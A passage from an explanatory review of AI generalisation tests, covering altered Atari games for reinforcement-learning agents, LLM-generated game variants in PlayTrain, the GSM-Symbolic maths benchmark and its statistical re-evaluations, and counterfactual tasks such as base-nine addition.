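The people in this comparison had also practised the base game, unlike a reference group chosen because it had never seen the original. The argument depends on this, because both the people and the models could have picked up habits from the original, and the comparison tests whose habits still worked after the change.

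The 2025 study did this on a larger scale, testing agents on 17 games and people on 15. The agents had been trained with several methods and got no further training on the variants. People practised the original game, then took tests on both the original and the variant. Human scores rose on most of the variants but fell on BankHeist and MsPacman. The agents' scores mostly dropped, often steeply. Agents trained with IMPALA, a method that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, lost more than half their score on 10 of 15 games. Some agents failed to cross the road in Freeway after the cars had stopped.

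Delfosse and colleagues report that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but their main text also gives a total of 134. They have not posted a revised version that resolves the discrepancy. The difference of six people is unlikely to change the overall pattern, though the exclusions removed a fifth of those who finished.

The argument does not apply to BankHeist and MsPacman. If people do worse on a variant, the variant may be harder, and the agent's loss has to be compared with the human loss. The argument applies to each game separately, so these two exceptions do not weaken it for the others.

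### How good a yardstick are people?

The test differed slightly for people and agents. The 2025 study reproduces an information page that describes the game's modification to players, although the consent form refers to unknown changes. A player who reads that the opponent will stand still can plan for it before the first ball, whereas the agent receives only the images. The warning probably matters little for stopped cars, since anyone can see that they have stopped, but it could help where the change is less obvious.

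People keep learning during a test, while the agent's policy is fixed, and this may have affected the 2024 scores. When the cars in Freeway all turned black, people's average rose from 21.7 crossings to 29.3, although black cars should not be much easier to avoid than coloured ones. Practice is a more natural explanation if people played the variant second, and chance is another, since an average could come from as few as three people. A rise in human scores is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a variant is simpler. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that the variant is no harder, but small human gains are hard to interpret.

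People also bring knowledge from outside the game. They have crossed roads, and know that a stationary car is not about to hit anyone. For the agent, a car is a patch of pixels whose movements have so far predicted when the agent loses ground. It has never had a reason to distinguish "wait for a gap" from "wait until the pixels look like this". The comparison shows that people adapt to the change and the agents do not, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from a better way of learning and how much from twenty or more years of other experience.

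The conclusion Delfosse and colleagues draw partly answers this objection. They argue that training and testing in the same environment is not enough to produce humanlike intelligence, and they call for routine tests outside the training conditions. The source of people's advantage doesn't matter for such tests, because an agent that fails when the traffic stops is unreliable regardless. The objection applies more strongly to the title of their paper, which suggests a comparison of intelligence between a person with a lifetime of experience and a program that knows one game.

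Their results for object-centred agents also bear on prior knowledge, because these agents are given some of it through input that already picks out the objects in the scene. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, OCCAM, which keeps the objects that matter for the task and masks the background. The performance of object-centred agents fell less than that of ordinary ones, but it still fell. This makes sense because masking the background stops an agent from relying on irrelevant scenery, but the misleading cue in Pong is the opponent's paddle, which is an object and stays in the picture.

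### Simpler for whom?

A change can make a game easier for people and harder for a program that learns from points. The 2024 experiments provide evidence for this because Delfosse and colleagues trained some agents on the variants. The table gives average scores for agents trained with PPO and for people, who practiced only on the originals.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, variant | Agent trained on variant | People, original | People, variant |
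|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars in columns | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| MsPacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
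| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In the first seven rows, agents trained on the variant did about as well as, or better than, the original agents had done on the original game, so those variants are not much harder for this kind of learner to master. This is arguably better evidence than the human scores, because the two sets of agents differ only in which version they practised. In Boxing, for example, people got worse with one arm, so the simplification argument does not apply. But scores dropped by only about 9 points for the retrained agents, compared with 89 for the original agents, so most of the original agents' drop must come from what they had learned.

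In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, removing the hazards let people walk to the end of the level, and their scores rose enormously. The original agents scored 0, and so did new agents trained from scratch on the variants. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the original agents had never been rewarded for reaching the end of the level, so they had not learned to do it. Agents can earn points by punching monkeys in Kangaroo and by jumping over barrels in Donkey Kong. Without the monkeys and barrels, the only points left are far away, and an agent that explores at random may never find them. The original agents' scores therefore show that they had not learned the goal of the game. But the scores are poor evidence that those agents relied on a misleading cue like the one in Pong, because the new agents failed too.

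In Frostbite, by contrast, a small drop in score conceals a large failure. When the ice blocks stopped moving, which made the game easier, the original agents lost only 48 points and kept most of their score. Agents trained on the still ice scored 991, more than three times what the original agents scored on it.

The size of the drops is hard to judge because points mean different things in different games, and a percentage does not always help. In Pong a score of zero is a draw, so "half the score" has no clear meaning. In Freeway the agents' scores fell 35% when the cars drove in columns, but their 20.4 crossings were still close to the human score of 22.4. A count such as IMPALA's 10 games out of 15 avoids averaging unlike scores, but the 50% line still marks a different amount of failure in each game. Higher human scores also do not show how much easier a variant is. Human scores in Frostbite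 rose sixfold, perhaps because people survived longer and each extra minute brought more points.

The simplification argument therefore best supports the modest claim that, in several games, agents with excellent scores had learned a method that depends on details no person would rely on. Pong is the clearest example because the detail has been identified. The results do not provide a common measure of how much agents differ from people.

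### Variants from a single prompt: PlayTrain

Editing a game's memory leaves the rest of the game unchanged, so it is well suited to controlled comparisons, but it can only alter what the original program keeps in memory. JAXAtari, a successor to HackAtari, rewrites the Atari games in new code. It includes LazyEnemy as a ready-made option that users can combine with other changes, though a person still has to program each change.

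In *PlayTrain* (September 2026), Truong, Ying and colleagues use a language model for that work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each game as a single JavaScript file that both people and agents play. Three of the researchers also worked on AI GameStore, whose games run too slowly for reinforcement learning. In PlayTrain, agents can train at more than a million steps a second on one machine with four graphics processors. At that rate, 100 million steps take about a minute and a half, so it is practical to train a new agent for each version of a game.

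To make a variant, the user describes the change in ordinary English. Truong and colleagues distinguish three kinds. *Parametric* variants change the values of important variables, *structural* variants change the layout of the game's world, and *visual or thematic* variants change how the game looks while its mechanics stay fixed. They give four examples:

| Base game | Variant | Kind | Model calls | Cost |
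|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Three balls at once, smaller bricks, and no replacement for a lost ball | Parametric | 3 | $0.07 |
| Qbert | A flat map, far larger than the original pyramid, that scrolls with the player | Structural | 2 | $0.14 |
| Flappy Bird | The bird has to fall through a hoop instead of flying through gaps | Structural | 5 | $0.16 |
| Frostbite | The arctic becomes a jungle | Thematic | 8 | $0.36 |

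The four variants took 26 minutes together, which is impressively fast, but they are less controlled than their labels suggest. The Breakout variant makes at least three changes. Doubling the number of brick columns from 8 to 16 changes a parameter. Not replacing a lost ball is closer to a new rule, and having three balls requires the player to divide attention and decide which one to save. If an agent did badly, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. It would be easy enough to ask for three separate variants, each with one change.

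The Flappy Bird variant keeps the same controls but changes both the goal and the layout. An agent that has learned to stay in the air now has to drop at the right moment. Nobody has measured whether this variant is what grid games call a "delta", with different steps of similar length, or something harder.

### What the automatic checks cover

PlayTrain runs four automatic checks on a generated game. The first confirms that the game works with Gymnasium, the standard software interface for training agents. The second starts two copies from the same seed, plays the same random actions in both and checks that the pictures are identical. The third checks that the pictures have the right size, contain at least five different pixel values and change within 30 steps. The fourth checks that the reward equals the change in score and that a finished game reports a valid ending.

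A game could pass all four checks and still be impossible to win. It could also ignore the user's request, or carry it out but change something else. The instructions to the language model contain a longer list of conditions, including that the score should change at least once in 500 random actions and that the game should end within 5,000. But even a game that met those conditions might be trivial or unfair. None of the checks measures difficulty or compares the variant with its base game. Truong and colleagues say that evaluating a new game definitively still requires people to play it.

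The jungle version of Frostbite shows why a comparison would be useful. Truong and colleagues describe it as exactly the same game with a different theme. The user asked only for it to be "jungle themed", but the standard instructions around that request told the model to rewrite the full file and allowed it to change the mechanics, rules and difficulty. About 300 lines changed in a program that originally had 377. By their timings, the time each step takes, excluding drawing, rose from about 12 microseconds to nearly 200. Extra scenery could explain the increase, since the program has to work out where to put it, so the increase does not prove that the rules changed. But it is larger than one would expect from new colours and shapes, and no automatic check would have caught a faster enemy or a narrower platform.

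The reported results also do not show how well skill carries over from a base game to its variant. Truong and colleagues trained agents on both versions in each pair and plotted their learning curves, which, like the retrained agents in HackAtari, show whether a variant can be learned. They do not report testing an agent trained on Breakout on the three-ball version without further training. Their 20 human participants played eight games for 100 seconds each, none of which was a variant. Researchers could use PlayTrain to repeat the simplification experiment with new kinds of change, but the performance gap between base games and variants has not yet been reported for agents or people.

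Truong and colleagues used a stricter check on Craftax-Classic, a survival game. They had Claude Code translate it into JavaScript and ran the translation alongside an existing version to confirm that the two stayed in the same state. They then made a first-person variant by changing only what the player sees. The same check would work for Frostbite if the arctic and jungle versions received the same seed and the same actions. Any difference in positions, lives or scores would show that more than the theme had changed.

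## Grade-school mathematics problems with new names and numbers

Word problems are easier to control than a game like Frostbite. A test maker can change the names and numbers in a problem, leave every other word alone and calculate the new answer with a formula. Giving Frostbite a jungle theme meant changing about 300 lines of code, so it is hard to be sure that only the scenery changed.

The best-known work of this kind starts from GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps to solve, mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GSM8K became a standard test for language models, and its questions and solutions were online throughout that time.

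### One template in full

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates. In its example, a woman gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 14.

The template has a slot for the woman's name and one for each number. The table shows the range for each number, the original values and two fillings. The first filling is from the published test, and the second is an illustration.

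| Slot | Range | Original | Filling 1 | Filling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 5 to 100 | 31 | 71 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 5 to 100 | 8 | 47 | 64 |
| Stacking rings | 5 to 100 | 9 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 100 to 500 | 62 | 238 | 231 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 85 to 200 | 14 | 90 | 130 |

The numbers also have to satisfy a constraint:

blocks + animals + rings + balls = total

This rules out a draw such as 90 blocks, 80 animals, 70 rings and a total of 150, which would leave a negative number of balls. Rearranging the same equation gives the answer rule, balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings). Many other templates need a divisibility constraint so that the answer is a whole number.

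Mirzadeh and colleagues automatically checked that each template's text contained none of the original values, that those values satisfied the template's conditions, and that its rule gave the official answer. They then read ten random fillings of each template and, after testing the models, rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Despite these checks, the toy template cannot produce the problem it came from. The original numbers add up correctly, but two of them are outside the template's ranges. The total was 62 and now has to be at least 100, and the answer was 14 and now has to be at least 85.

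In VarBench, Qian and colleagues automated more of the process. A language model picks out the numbers, rewrites the question with slots and writes a short Python function that computes the answer. People check that the function's inputs match the slots and that it returns the official answer for the original numbers. If the function fails either check, the model tries again. The range of values for each slot is hard to check automatically, so people had to review the ranges and changed many of them.

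Qian and colleagues also adapted the method to multiple-choice questions, where the answer options are easier to replace than the wording. For example, for a question about which technology is most recent, the language model proposes up to ten new correct options and ten new wrong ones.

### Fewer clauses, more clauses and an irrelevant one

GSM-Symbolic also has three versions that change the structure of the problems. One removes a clause from each problem, another adds one clause, and the third adds two. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate these versions with a problem about the price of a 60-minute phone call.

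| Version | Pricing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer (M1) | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Standard | The price drops to $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes | $31 |
| One clause more (P1) | It drops again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses more (P2) | A bill of more than $10 also gets a 25% discount | $18 |

A solver who ignores the added clauses gets the problem wrong. In the longest version, the solver has to work out 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = 24 and then take 25% off the total. Almost anyone could therefore be expected to score lower on P1 or P2, which makes a lower score weak evidence of memorisation.

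The last version, NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

### The results of October 2024

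Mirzadeh and colleagues filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, which they arranged into 50 tests with one question from each template. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

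| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause fewer | One more | Two more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 24.5 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

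Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their 50 variant scores, often by more than one standard deviation. They mention contamination as one explanation. Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, fell more when the numbers changed, and fell further when both changed. Scores also varied between variants, with a gap of about 15 points between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst. The researchers found this variation concerning because the steps needed to solve each problem had not changed.

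GSM-Symbolic concluded that the models probably could not reason logically and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. Its results for the strongest models don't fit this conclusion well. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, o1-mini's rose by 1.5 points, and o1-preview still scored 94% on problems with two extra clauses.

The size of the gap also depends a great deal on who makes the templates. GPT-4o lost 19.5 points in VarBench, which made a seemingly identical change to problems from the same collection. The number ranges are a likely reason, though the prompts and the selection of problems also differed. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to stay close to the original numbers, whereas VarBench allowed much larger ones, such as pocket money of $68 a day instead of $5.

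### Was the drop more than chance?

The paper attracted a great deal of attention, and statisticians' objections soon followed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, began with the variation between sets. A model that sometimes slips will get some fillings right and others wrong, as a person would. If it has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and the answers are independent, its score on a 100-question test has this standard deviation:

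SD = √(100 × p × (1 − p))

For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.82, the formula gives 3.8 points. The observed figure was 3.4, so the variation was no greater than expected from occasional slips. The formula also predicts more variation as p falls towards one half, which is roughly what happened when Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses. With two more clauses, it gives 5.0 points for Phi-3.5-mini, and the observed figure was 6.3. Occasional slips are therefore enough to explain why the variation increased, though something else may have contributed to the size of the increase.

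The drop itself is harder to assess because there are only 100 original problems. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them. If they are a sample of the problems that could have been chosen, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead treated the 88% as exact and tested only whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from it. That average has a standard error of about half a point, so the 5.9-point difference appears highly significant.

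When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants: Phi-2, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1. One model, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. They also compared seven models together, one for each model family or version they considered reasonably independent, and found some evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 for the larger models and 0.078 for the smaller ones).

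Two of the four individual results may be due to an error in the published scores. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same average on the variants, 74.6, and the same standard deviation. The two versions of Gemma-7B also share a score, 25.6, as do three other pairs. These look like copied entries. In a later rerun, Gemma-7B scored 48.0 on the originals and 47.7 on the variants, and Llama 3 8B's score fell by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6.

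Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they view reasoning differently. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it again when only the names change, and the models often did not. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard is a reasonable ideal, but any solver who makes random slips will fall short of it. A pupil with a 90% chance of getting each question right will miss about a tenth of the renamed problems whose originals they solved, even without having memorised any of the originals.

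### Allowing for the difficulty of each template

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and kept the result for every question. This let them use a mixed model, a statistical method that takes account of which template a question came from. They write it as:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" is whether the language model answered a question correctly. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. "Id" is the template, and the term (1|Id) gives each template its own starting level of difficulty. The quantity of interest is the coefficient of "Variant", which is used to test whether being a variant makes a question less likely to be answered correctly, after accounting for some templates being harder than others.

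The allowance matters because 50 fillings of one template are much less informative than 50 unrelated problems. A model that cannot handle discounts, for example, may fail all 50 fillings of a discount problem for the same reason. The difference in information can be calculated with a formula for the effective sample size. To test how much the results depended on the choice of templates, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model.

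The result is an odds ratio. For Phi-2 it was 0.23, so the model's odds of answering a variant correctly were 23% of its odds on the original. If Phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving an original (odds of 4 to 1), it would have about a 48% chance of solving a variant (odds of 0.92 to 1).

Eight of the 20 models performed significantly worse, and none performed significantly better. At the usual 5% level, 20 tests would produce about one false alarm on average even if no model's performance had really changed. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's decline remained significant.

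Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, with a median loss of 5.8 points across all 20. A test with only 100 originals can easily miss a loss of that size, so the other 12 results are not evidence of no drop. But the 19 drops are not independent confirmations, because every model answered the same originals. If those happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would lose points.

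### Larger numbers

Some evidence suggests that the originals were easier. Długosz and colleagues extracted all the whole numbers written as digits from both sets of questions and found that the variants had larger ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in the variants, but judged that the range of numbers had not increased significantly.

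Larger numbers matter because small language models make mistakes in arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly added numbers of various lengths, then used the results to estimate how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall, though one template may not be typical. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

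Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that arithmetic errors caused the larger losses on the versions with added clauses. They checked the equations in Gemma-2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations, those rates give a 95.7% chance of getting them all right on an original and 93.4% on a variant. That difference is about 2 points, compared with the model's measured loss of 7.9 points in the 2024 paper and 3.4 in the rerun.

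To separate the size of the numbers from the other changes, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load:

Load = sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the question

The original toy problem uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62 and has a load of 5.1. Valeria's version uses 71, 47, 30 and 238 and has a load of 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers alone would roughly halve its odds on this problem, for example lowering a 90% chance of success to about 82%.

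They then added the load to the mixed model for the eight language models with a significant drop.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
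| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight drops were no longer significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved much closer to 1, so number size is a good explanation for much of its drop, but for Gemma-2B it hardly moved. Gemma-2B and Mathstral-7B ended up with the same odds ratio, 0.49, but only Mathstral-7B's is significant, because the estimate for Gemma-2B is less certain. "Half of the cases" is therefore a fair count of the drops that lost significance, but it overstates how many drops the larger numbers explain.

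Both kinds of mistake can also occur in one answer. In the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got −80, and said that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is arithmetic, but the second is about what to do with the numbers, so a calculator would not have prevented it.

### Different prompts, different failures

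Długosz and colleagues looked for causes by changing the format of the eight solved examples. One format reworded the solutions, and another divided them into what is given, what to find and the solution. In two more, one with that structure and one without, the model wrote a Python function and a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows scores on the original problems and then on the variants.

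| Model | Original format | Reworded | Structured | Code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 | 66.0 → 63.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 16.0 → 13.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 77.7 | 75.0 → 78.9 | 78.0 → 79.6 |
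| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

Phi-2 is the clearest case. It did much worse on the variants than on the originals in every format where it had to calculate for itself, though the gap was smaller with reworded examples. When it wrote code, it did about equally well on both sets. Długosz and colleagues infer that its main weakness is arithmetic. This is plausible, since writing code raised its score on the variants by more than 20 points and barely changed its score on the originals. But the original format also made Phi-2 leave many questions blank, so arithmetic may not be the only cause.

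They suggest that the structured format helped Gemma-2B keep track of which number belonged to which object. The scores support this less well, because the gap closed mainly through a drop from 21 to 12 on the originals, while the score on the variants rose by less than four points. Chance could produce much the same pattern, and so would a format that disrupted the model's recall of the originals.

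Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B had significant drops only in the original format, and the size of the numbers did not explain them. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these drops except reliance on patterns from training. But Gemma-2-9B also lost 5.5 points with reworded examples, compared with 7.9 in the original format. Only the 7.9-point loss is significant, but the two losses are too similar to show that rewording made a difference.

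Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the examples were reworded or structured, and its scores fell sharply on both sets. Długosz and colleagues compare this to a person trying to do two tasks at once, because the model had to solve the problem while following an unfamiliar layout. The remaining three models had no significant drop in the new formats, apart from a borderline one for Phi-3.5-mini when it wrote code. But Gemma-7B-it still lost 6.4 points when it wrote code, and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 lost 5.8 with structured examples, so it isn't clear that their drops went away.

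These explanations come from scores alone, and Długosz and colleagues present them as hypotheses that would need a look inside the models.

### How much of the 2024 claim survives

Many small open models of 2024 probably did somewhat worse on these variants than on the original problems. Phi-2's drop is well established. Most of the others dropped by a few points, partly because the variants used larger numbers. The rest of the drop could come from memorization, solution methods that fail when details change, or chance in which original problems were chosen. It is still reasonable to suspect contamination in Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, but nobody gave the problems to a reference group that had never seen GSM8K.

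These results do not show that language models cannot reason and only imitate solutions they have seen. That conclusion never fitted GPT-4o or the o1 models well, and ordinary slips would produce the variation between fillings that seemed to support it. A later paper from Apple, *AbstRaL* (2025), is also more cautious, describing such drops in its abstract as a problem especially for smaller models.

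The re-evaluation covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2024, let alone those of 2026. It also left out the versions with extra clauses, including the one with by far the largest drops.

### The irrelevant clause

Chance cannot explain the NoOp result. When the problems included an irrelevant clause, Phi-3-mini lost more than 60 points, and even o1-preview lost about 15. Ivanova and colleagues, who were sceptical of most of the other findings, confirmed that every model did significantly worse on these problems than on the originals. They considered this the most interesting part of the paper.

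It is less clear what the models were doing wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn statements into operations without understanding them, such as multiplying when a problem mentions a discount. In one problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, with the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

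Another of their examples is less convincing. Someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins? The official answer must be $60, since donating food does not change what it cost. Both o1 models answered $39 by counting only the food that was left. But a reader might reasonably wonder why the question includes the donation if it does not affect the answer.

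*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this suspicion with a March 2026 rerun on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp problems, so the rerun used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117.

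For example, it rejected a clause in which officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and changed them from three points to two, which would affect his total. It kept a clause offering a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer.

On the full set, the drop was about as large as in 2024. On the 117 questions with clearly irrelevant clauses, it was between 0 and 2 points for all three models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the three was the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why its drop disappeared. The drop depended on the choice of clauses, which suggests that many of the lost points came from faulty variants.

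However, GPT-5.5 may have filtered out fair but tricky problems, because a language model is likely to call a clause ambiguous if it misleads language models. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses where GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly. The drop was close to zero with either selection, which is reassuring, but both judges were language models. Having people solve the same problems could settle much of this. If they also subtract the donated loaves, the question is unclear; otherwise, the models have made a mistake.

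One of the 2024 experiments gives some evidence against a purely charitable reading of the models' errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight solved examples with other NoOp problems, whose solutions ignored the extra clause. A model that had included such clauses only to accommodate the questioner could have learned from these examples to leave them out. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These two small models apparently had real trouble ignoring irrelevant facts, even if GPT-4o did not.

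The rerun found no measurable weakness of this kind in the newer models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats grade-school arithmetic as a test that current models have saturated, and recommends harder tests for measuring their limits. However, it compares variants with and without the extra clause, so it does not measure how much Claude Opus 4.6 gains from having seen the original GSM8K problems. That gain would be difficult to detect anyway, because scores are near the maximum on both sets.

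## Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Keeping a problem the same but changing a rule is a more demanding test than putting new numbers in a word problem. A model that has learned to add can handle new numbers in the usual way. But 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten and 100 in base nine, which has no digit 9, so a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. The units add up to nine (7 + 2), so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column also adds up to nine (2 + 6 + 1), so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again.

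A model that recites the familiar answer, 89, gets this wrong, and the mistake is easy to recognise because base nine has no digit 9. The prompt has to say which base applies, which makes the test easier in that respect than the altered Atari games, where agents had to cope with new mechanics without notice.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such a variant a *counterfactual task*. They treat a task as a function whose answer depends on an input and on the conditions that apply:

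answer = f_w(x)

Here x is the input (27 + 62), w is the set of conditions (base nine) and f is the general procedure (adding column by column and carrying). Most new test questions change x, but a counterfactual task changes w, and f should still work. If the usual and changed conditions are equally hard, a model that has learned f in a general form should do about as well under both, while a model that has learned only the usual case should do worse under the changed conditions.

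### Eleven altered tasks

Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks and gave them to four models from early 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model has to judge whether a four-move opening is legal. Moving a knight to f3, one of the most common first moves in ordinary chess, becomes illegal because no knight can reach that square from its new position. Opening with a knight to g3 becomes legal.

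The table gives GPT-4's results on eight of the tasks when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its results on a check of whether it understood the new condition.

| Task | Changed condition | Usual (%) | Altered (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
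| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | All four compass directions reversed | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must share a number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
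| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

Half the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, which makes the chess result worse than it looks. The smallest drop is in logic, and Wu and colleagues suspect that models take a shortcut there. If the test maker replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout, a model can swap the word back and solve the original problem.

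The base-nine addition test included only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base nine and added in base ten would have scored zero. As a result, every sum in the test involves a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base ten do not. This makes the test slightly harder, but it can't explain a 60-point drop in a model that was nearly perfect in base ten.

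Models also did better when the changed condition was a familiar one. All of them did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than the distance of those bases from ten would suggest. Among the alternative guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop-D, a common one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect like memorisation.

But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's base-nine score rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but a model that had only memorised base-ten sums could hardly have gained 50 points from 16 examples. GPT-4 seems instead to have had a fairly general method that it did not reliably use. Wu and colleagues' conclusion allows for this, since they think reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that models that scored higher on the usual tasks mostly scored higher on the altered ones.

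### What the comprehension check rules out

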